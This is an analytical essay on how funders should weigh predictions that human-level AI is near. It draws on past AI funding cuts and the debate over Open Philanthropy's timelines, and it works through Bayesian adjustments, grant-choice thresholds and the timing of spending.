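Japan's 1981 plan for "intelligent computers" promised something closer to human-level AI than the expert systems that companies were buying. The United States responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium meant to keep the country competitive. In Britain, the Alvey report led the government to restore the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

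The American and British funders could act on Japan's prediction without believing it, as long as they worried about falling behind if it came true. Britain cut AI research after earlier predictions weren't met, and within about a decade was paying for it again, partly because Japan had made new predictions. Stopping and restarting probably wasted money, since researchers who leave a field take their skills with them.

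The Japanese project failed to produce intelligent computers but ran for roughly its planned ten years. It is hard to say how much anyone lost by believing in it, because both the Japanese and the American programmes also covered chip design and the ways people interact with computers, which could be useful whether or not the machines became intelligent. Some private spending on AI in the 1980s also paid off. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year.

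### What the cuts cost

Hutchins blames the 1966 report for ten years of neglect of machine translation in the United States and an even longer gap in government funding. Some American projects continued, one at Wayne State University until 1972 and another at the University of Texas until 1975. Research also went on in Canada, France and Germany (Hutchins, 2014), and Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that the field revived in the 1980s with new methods. He thinks the United States fell behind in work on several languages at once. But he accepts that the committee was right about the poor quality of the translations, which didn't seem to justify the money.

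Funders seem to have lost more by dismissing neural networks for too long. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple networks could do. Research funding then "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, though much larger and more complex than those in the book.

However, more money in the 1970s might not have brought them much sooner. In 1963 Claude Shannon called research on neural networks important in the long run, but expected no spectacular results for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He noted that the networks of the time had at most a few thousand simulated neurons. Extra funding could have led to better training methods some years earlier, but computers would still have been far too slow to train anything like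 a modern language model.

Continuing to fund a little of the research would have been cheap. Pierce's committee estimated that a large centre for computational linguistics would cost $600,000 to $700,000 a year. At that price, a similar centre for neural networks would have cost $12 million to $14 million over twenty years, before inflation. Hutchins thinks the government had already spent about that much on machine translation.

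### Open Philanthropy's assumptions about timelines

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a funder whose views on timelines are unusually well documented. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, though he never assumed it was more likely than not. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been one of the organisation's focus areas even without the estimate of at least 10%, but that the estimate was important to giving it such a high priority.

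The table shows how his forecasts changed, along with those of his colleague Ajeya Cotra.

| When | Who | Forecast for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 |
| 2020 | Cotra | About 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra | 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
| 2025 | Karnofsky | Over 50% by about 2031 |

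Cotra's 2020 forecast came from her biological anchors model. Karnofsky drew on that model and several other in-house reports for his 2021 forecast, which he published in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog, Cold Takes. Machine-learning researchers had reviewed the model, but Karnofsky acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

It is unclear how much the model influenced grants. Cotra's draft carried a warning that it did not represent the organisation's view, and Karnofsky described it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as a tool for informing timelines, not a complete method for setting them. But Eliezer Yudkowsky says staff told him that Cotra's work represented the views that would decide whether his own organisation, MIRI, received funding.

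### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly reasoned beliefs control its money. He argued that it lacked urgency because it expected AGI about 30 years after 2020, that it put the risk of catastrophe too low, and that it promoted these views at the expense of better ones. He compared its estimate of a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 to a respectable-looking passenger's announcement, aboard a sinking ship, of a 10% chance that it will sink within a week.

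Yudkowsky invited others to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT, people who predicted earlier dates had controlled substantial funding or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such dates. Evidence that staff were free to disagree in private would not be enough.

He posted the same text on the forum LessWrong, where several people who knew the organisation well replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. One agreed that if the organisation had to be assigned a single view in 2020, its median estimate would be about 30 years away. But this person thought the date had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for an early arrival, when their work can change more. Another believed most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years.

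Suppose a funder sees a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came later. The early case then contributes 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, to the grant's expected value, and the later case contributes 0.85. The funder should therefore aim mainly at early arrival, even while thinking it unlikely. At a 50% chance, the early case would contribute 5, over three times as much, which would be a reason to spend more on AI. Expecting AGI late could therefore have led funders to spend too little on AI, while hardly changing which AI grants they chose. Karnofsky said in 2016 that the probability affected the priority he gave to AI, which supports this possibility.

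Karnofsky replied that a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action. He said he had spent a lot of time working out what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted less work on policy and more aggressive funding of technical research. In his view, a good forecast of AGI's arrival doesn't guarantee good grants, much as a trader can make sound decisions without precisely forecasting a share price.

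This is a reasonable defence, but it comes from the person whose decisions are in question. Both men also have other interests in the dispute. Yudkowsky co-founded an organisation that sought Open Philanthropy's money, and Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. Nobody in the discussion broke down the grants by the timeline each one assumed, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

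Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared speaking openly would persuade others to build AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. If that account is right, people outside the organisation saw the matter as less urgent than some of its advisers did. Tom Davidson, who also worked there, later published a model with earlier dates than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who worked on it said the basic version existed by December 2021, so ChatGPT's release can't explain the model's conclusions.

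Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EAs", people at Oxford involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. The philosopher Toby Ord answered with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight participants' median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. These results are strong evidence against the claim about Oxford, but little evidence about who controlled the money at Open Philanthropy.

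Other replies pointed out that nobody yet knows whether Cotra's date was wrong. She defined transformative AI as software able to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, still considered 2050 a reasonable median for this, though his own was 2045. Yudkowsky's implied dates could also prove wrong. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One participant thought that Cotra's forecast would look better than his if AI capable of killing everyone arrived after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that his main point was that nobody knew the date.

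### Matthews and the early safety careers

Dylan Matthews made the opposite mistake to the funders of machine translation. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended an effective altruism conference and found that most people wanted to talk about AI risk. He worried in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. He also thought the people planning careers around AI were making a bad bet.

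In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that this was wrong. The people he had met included Chris Olah, who more or less founded a field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if AI were about to matter so much. He later decided that they were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had too little reason to try.

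His change of mind carries some weight because he is admitting a public error, but he now works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded this kind of work for years. He also chose three people who became influential and doesn't count those who made the same bet and achieved little. Two of the three hadn't yet moved to full-time AI safety work in 2015. Their careers are good evidence that taking AI seriously early could lead to influence, but they don't confirm any predicted date for human-level AI, which hasn't arrived.

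### What a different allocation would have achieved

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these funders had chosen differently, and comparing countries gives only a rough idea. Canada, France and Germany continued machine translation research after the United States had largely stopped, yet many of the leading language models, which translate well, now come from American companies. This suggests that the American cuts did no permanent damage, but the country's wealth and computer industry could have made up for damage that would have lasted elsewhere.

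Open Philanthropy can't be compared even roughly with another funder, because no similar funder spent as much on AI risk while assuming much earlier dates. People would also disagree about which results were good even if they knew exactly when human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thinks many of the papers Open Philanthropy paid for did harm. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, and people who think that company has made AI safer will judge the grant very differently from those who think the company sped up a dangerous race.

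Matthews's original worry is slightly easier to quantify. Researchers can estimate how many deaths a donation to a malaria charity prevents, so a funder can calculate roughly what it gave up by spending the money on AI risk instead. It can't do the same for a decision to spend nothing on AI risk, because the loss would depend on how likely a catastrophe was and how much the grants reduced that likelihood.

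## How should a funder weigh a prediction that human-level AI is near?

Suppose that in December 2026 the head of an AI company says human-level AI will arrive within three years, which means before 2030. A funder can't check this yet but still has to choose between grants. The funder could restate the claim in a form that can be checked, look up the speaker's record, adjust for the speaker's interests, combine the result with other forecasts, and test whether the answer changes the grant. A funder who is short of time can start with the last step, because many disputes about dates don't affect the choice. The probabilities and grant values in the worked examples are illustrative.

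### Restating the claim

A checkable claim has a deadline, a probability and an event that outsiders could recognise. The event is the hardest of these to define. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a fellow forecaster who knows at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a concrete question.

A funder can narrow the choice by asking what event would make the grant's work too late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord counts AI as transformative at roughly the point where it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chose this point because it is likely to disrupt any plan that hasn't produced results by then. A programme that trains safety researchers could lose most of its value once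 AI does research better than its graduates, even if no machine can wire a house. A programme that retrains truck drivers depends on a different event, which could come years earlier or later.

Some speakers won't agree to any restatement of their predictions. A funder learns little from these predictions because the speakers could call almost any outcome a success.

### Looking up the record

The most direct way to use a speaker's record is to push back the new date based on their past delays. Suppose the company head has made three predictions that eventually came true. Two products promised in six months took nine and 12 months, and one promised in 12 months took 24. The ratios of actual to promised time are 1.5, 2 and 2. Multiplying "within three years" by the median ratio of 2 gives six years, or the end of 2032. The delays were three, six and 12 months, and adding the median delay of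 six months instead gives mid-2030.

The two methods differ more for longer forecasts. For a prediction of five years, doubling gives the end of 2036 and adding six months gives mid-2032. Both methods also leave out overdue promises, and counting those would make the speaker's record look worse.

A factor learned on six-month claims may well not apply to five-year ones. A six-month claim usually concerns something the company has already partly built, and the delay comes from finishing it and getting people to use it. A five-year claim depends on research that nobody has done yet, so the error could be much larger and could go in either direction. Sempere adds that forecasters may learn from short questions to expect slower change than people think, which could mislead them over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, guesses that company leaders'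 dates for AGI are too early, "but maybe only by a few years". This correction adds a delay instead of multiplying the wait, and nobody can test it yet.

A good record can also mislead when the event is rare. Sempere gives the example of a worldwide pandemic with a true chance of 2% a year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who says 2% for about 50 years, on average. Even after the pandemic comes, their Brier scores barely differ. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the squared errors add up to 1.00 for the forecaster who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%. A funder who followed the best record would probably have been relying on the forecaster who said 0% when the pandemic came.

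### Adjusting for interest

The next step is to ask how likely the speaker would be to make this prediction if it were false. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Suppose the funder starts from a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive within three years, or odds of 1 to 9. The company head would say "within three years" with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 14%. A source with no stake might say the same thing with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were not. That likelihood ratio is 10, which would raise the probability from 10% to about 53%.

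| Source and statement | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head says "within three years" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Company head declines to say it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Source with no stake says it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| Source with no stake declines to say it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 5.5% |

The disinterested source is less likely than the company head to say that human-level AI is near when it is. Its statement is still much stronger evidence, because it so rarely says that human-level AI is near when it isn't.

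The second row shows why a statement against interest counts for more. The company head has a strong incentive to announce that AGI is near, and would nearly always do so if it were true. Declining to say it therefore divides the odds by four, while saying it multiplies them by only 1.5. Silence from a disinterested source only roughly halves the odds, since such people often keep quiet anyway. By the same reasoning, a well-known sceptic who concedes that AGI is close should change a funder's estimate more than an enthusiast who repeats it.

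Interests aren't always obvious, though. If a company is playing down its progress to avoid regulation, a cautious statement doesn't go against its interest. Statements against interest can also simply be wrong, as OpenAI's forecast that more significant discoveries wouldn't come until 2028 was.

The funder has to guess the two probabilities, and the speaker's record is the best guide. Someone who has said "within three years" every year for a decade would evidently say it whether or not it was true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the funder should stay at about 10%. The funder shouldn't then also move the predicted date later, because that would count the same failed predictions twice.

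The result for the disinterested source depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. If that rate is 15% instead of 5%, the probability rises to 27% instead of 53%. It also matters who chose the source. If 20 academics each have an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An applicant who searches for a supportive expert will therefore usually find one even if the claim is false. The existence of such an expert has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, hardly better than the company head's announcement.

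### Combining the result with other sources

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when the sources are independent. If ten company heads all say "within three years" and the funder multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each, the probability goes from 10% to about 87%. That is far too high if all ten have the same motive and are reacting to the same benchmark results, because together they are then little more evidence than one. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so even sources that look separate can make the same mistake.

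When sources give probabilities, averaging is safer. Suppose four groups put the chance of arrival before 2030 at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The mean is 22.5% and the median is 17.5%. If the funder gives half the weight to the 50% group and divides the rest equally among the others, the weighted mean is about 32%.

A principled basis for those weights is hard to find. 80,000 Hours compares company leaders, published AI researchers, forecasters on Metaculus and two groups of superforecasters, and finds a serious weakness in each. Even the two groups of superforecasters disagreed widely. In 2022, those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by about 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a small group that had studied AI more closely, gave the same chance for about 2029, using the same definition of AGI. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain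 some of the gap, but the choice of forecasters probably explains part of it too.

A funder could weight long-range forecasts by the forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to develop such weights, but they admit that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to AGI. Sempere calls the method a "Faustian bargain" for that reason, but thinks a funder might reasonably accept it if the other methods are bad enough. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-term estimates of risk, so weighting by accuracy would have changed the combined estimates very little.

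A funder can act without deciding exactly how much weight each prediction deserves. 80,000 Hours points out that if 30% of experts thought an aeroplane would explode and 70% thought it wouldn't, the lack of consensus would be no reason to board. How likely near-term human-level AI has to be before it matters to a funder depends on what the funder could do about it.

### Testing whether the answer changes the grant

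Suppose the funder can make only one of two grants. Grant A would pay for safety measures that a laboratory could adopt next year, and grant B would pay for a new university research centre.

| | Value if AI arrives before 2030 | Value if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 2 |
| Grant B | 1 | 6 |

If p is the chance of arrival before 2030, grant A has an expected value of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. Grant B has an expected value of p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. The two are equal when 13p = 4, so A is better once p exceeds about 31%.

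If one adviser says 5% and another says 20%, the funder should choose B either way. At 5%, A is worth 2.4 and B is worth 5.75. At 20%, A is worth 3.6 and B is worth 5. The funder doesn't need to settle that dispute, but one between 20% and 50% would be worth more time.

To reach the 31% threshold from 10%, the funder needs a prediction strong enough to multiply the odds by four. The company head's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the probability only to 14%, and the funder still chooses B. If the company head would say "within three years" 90% of the time when it is true, he or she would have to say it less than 22.5% of the time when it is false for the announcement to change the decision. The disinterested source's prediction has a ratio of 10, which is enough to switch the funder to A.

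The values in the table deserve at least as much scrutiny as the probability. If grant A were worth 30 in the early case instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 12%, so the dispute between 5% and 20% would then matter. A funder who fears being caught unprepared should raise the value of preparing but not the probability, because raising both would count the danger twice.

Sarma and colleagues describe both sides of that fear. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, people who prepared in the 2020s will have built up expertise and monitoring earlier than they needed to. But money spent on a speculative scenario can't go to present problems, and premature rules can discourage research without anyone being able to count what was lost. People can also cite a possible catastrophe to justify almost any amount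 of spending. A funder can guard against this by writing down a value for the late case too, as the table does, because that value includes the losses from preparing too early.

### Spreading money across dates

Few funders have to choose a single grant, and the first million dollars in an area usually does more good than the tenth. Suppose the value of each grant grows with the square root of the money it receives, so that half the money achieves about 71% as much. The best plan is then to divide the budget in proportion to the squares of the two grants' expected values. Grant A should get about 15% of the money if p is 5%, and about 34% if p is 20%. So a dispute about p can affect how much each grant should get even if it doesn't affect which grant is better.

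In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for the full range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years away to 100. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results.

Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, about as long as a book takes to have much effect. Assuming the book would be worthless in that case, he discounts its value by 20%. A discount that small often doesn't change which project is best, since the best option may be several times as good as the next. But someone who sees a 60% chance would have to discount the book by 60%. Ord also accepts that work on AI risk may do more good now, while few people are doing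 it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the chance of each arrival date from how much good a person could do if AI arrived then. It tentatively concludes that people who can start work on AI takeover risk immediately will achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in the next few years, but that money may achieve more if this happens around 2035. The reason is that organisations can't hire and train people fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. If these conclusions are right, a funder and a researcher with the same forecast should prepare for different dates.

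The value of some grants depends on when human-level AI arrives. Forethought suggests that outreach to school pupils and support for junior politicians are worthwhile mainly if it arrives late, while detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon. Other grants are useful whatever the date, or nearly so. Sarma and colleagues put expertise in evaluating AI systems, methods for tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination in this group.

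Suppose grant C, for an independent testing laboratory, is worth 5 whenever AI arrives. It beats B when p is above 20% and beats A when p is below 37.5%, so it is the best single grant for a funder who can only say that p is between 20% and 37%. A funder confident that p is 5% would get more value from B.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety discussed in these debates, combines several of these approaches. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes one team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the funder's other AI teams cover a range of dates. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI comes late.

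### Spending now or later

An early arrival date may be a reason to spend money quickly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for calculating how quickly. In the model, a single funder divides money between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before, and influence gets more expensive as other people compete for it. The model calculates which spending plan gives the best chance of AGI going well, given the funder's beliefs about when it will arrive.

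If making AGI safe is hard and the median arrival date is 2030, a funder's best plan is to spend about 35% of its capital a year until 2030. With a median of 2040, the rate falls to about 8%. In 2022, funders were spending at most 3% a year. Choosing the right rate matters much more if AGI is near. The best plan does 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year if the median is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better if the median is 2050 and the problem is hard.

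The exact percentages deserve little trust because Cook and Corlouer guessed many of the inputs and acknowledge that the model handles research by other people poorly. A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives a rate of only about 3% a year in the decades around the median date. Both models imply that a funder should spend faster as that date approaches, but the right speed depends on details that neither model can determine.

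Belief in short timelines can also be a reason to delay giving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that investments in AI will grow 10 to 100 times. A donor could then spend the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, and hire AI workers faster than people can be recruited. They present this as early-stage research and think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

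Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a large donor should give away 30% to 50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% MacAskill suggested in a draft. Its main argument is that other donors' shares in AI companies will grow just as fast as the large donor's own. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the field's funding. If that donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other people's giving might have reached $1 trillion a year, and the donor would provide about 1%.

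The disagreement is about how quickly the value of a donated dollar falls as giving grows. Suppose waiting multiplies the donor's money by ten but has a 30% chance of coming too late. Waiting is better if each later dollar does more than 1/(10 × 0.7), or about one-seventh, as much good as a dollar does now. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to total giving, as Manifund assumes, waiting is worse once total giving grows more than sevenfold, which could easily happen. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites a projection that new AI fortunes could bring about $40 billion a year into philanthropy, though not all would go to AI safety.

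Manifund has an interest in donors giving soon, and its article suggests a $100 million gift to its own grantmaking programme. But its other main argument can be judged apart from that interest. Organisations need time to find out what works, hire people and earn trust, and giving them a lot of money all at once can't replace that time. Coefficient Giving agrees, and considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. MacAskill also agrees that some spending now makes later spending more effective, so the practical question is how much of a large donor's money new organisations can use well.

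### Do forecasts ever inform decisions?

All of this assumes that a funder would change a grant because of a forecast. Sempere objects that AI forecasts are rarely tied to decisions. The first questions in Metaculus's AI tournament asked about the number of papers on language processing, software's share of the US economy and the price of computer chips. The answers might improve someone's general understanding, but it is hard to name a decision that depends on them. He suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how a funder will later judge its own grants.

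Others have since made the complaint more forcefully. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. *why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that even organisations that champion forecasting seldom use it for their own grants. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its fund for forecasting projects.

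The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. The best public example in the reply of forecasts having influence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their forecasts also showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects were not about benchmark progress. These results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to offer money for better benchmarks. According to the reply, forecasts have also influenced AI companies and government agencies, but most of the details are confidential.

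The confidential successes should count for little under the procedure described above, because someone whose job depends on forecasting would probably mention them anyway. The writer's admission in the reply that typical experts and superforecasters have been disappointing on AI progress deserves more weight, because it goes against the writer's interest. So does the original complaint, because its author would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

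The objection applies to many past questions, but a funder can avoid the problem by working out the threshold first. In the choice between A and B, the only useful question about dates is whether the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 31%. The funder can also calculate the value of a study that would help answer it. Suppose the current estimate is 20%, so B is the better grant and is worth 5. A study has a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 50%, in which case the funder would switch to A, worth 6. Otherwise the estimate falls to 12.5%, and B is worth 5.375. The expected value with the study is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5.375, or 5.5, so the study adds 0.5, a tenth of the value of the grant. A study that could move the estimate only to 10% or 30% would add nothing, however accurate it was, because the funder would choose B either way.

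Forecasts are also more useful if they are conditional on what the funder does. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would change that chance. A funder can instead ask how likely a laboratory is to adopt a safety measure with the grant and without it. The institute's head has found that such conditional forecasts are often the most helpful. They are harder to score, because the funder either makes the grant or doesn't, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked.

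Funders can also practise forecasting on their own grants. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often give probabilities for what a grant will achieve, to test and refine their judgement. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, and each concerns a decision the forecaster made.

### What to ask an applicant

An applicant who justifies a project by saying that AGI is near should be able to answer five requests.

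| Ask for | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The event that would make the project too late or unnecessary | "AGI", with no test |
| Probabilities | The chance of that event by 2030, 2035 and 2045 | A single year |
| Interim milestones | Results expected within six to 24 months, and what the applicant would change if they didn't come | Results that almost everyone expects |
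| Past forecasts | Dated originals, including the wrong ones | A few remembered successes |
| Declared interests | Shares, employers, and whether the project makes sense only if AI comes soon | "None", from someone whose salary depends on the grant |

Milestones are useful only if people with different timelines expect different results. Suppose an applicant gives an 80% chance that AI will complete software projects lasting several weeks by the end of 2027, and a sceptical adviser gives 30%. Success would favour the applicant's view by a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and failure would favour the adviser's by 3.5. Sarma and colleagues suggest two reasons to reconsider longer timelines: AI gaining this ability, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against responding automatically, because it is hard to know in advance what passing a threshold will mean. A funder could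 pay half of a grant at the start and review the rest when the milestone falls due.

If a funder asks applicants to bet on AGI itself, their bets may not reflect what they believe. Sempere points out that if people collect their winnings only after AI has made everyone immensely rich, the winnings will hardly matter, so forecasters have a reason to lean towards "no" whatever they believe. Bets on milestones that come due within two years mostly avoid this problem.

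Many applicants will also report a 40% chance of early arrival if they learn that the funder supports projects like A only when that chance exceeds 31%. The funder should therefore use its own probability for every application and treat applicants' figures as evidence of how carefully they think. It should mainly ask applicants what their project would achieve if AI came early and if it came late, because they usually know more about this than the funder does.
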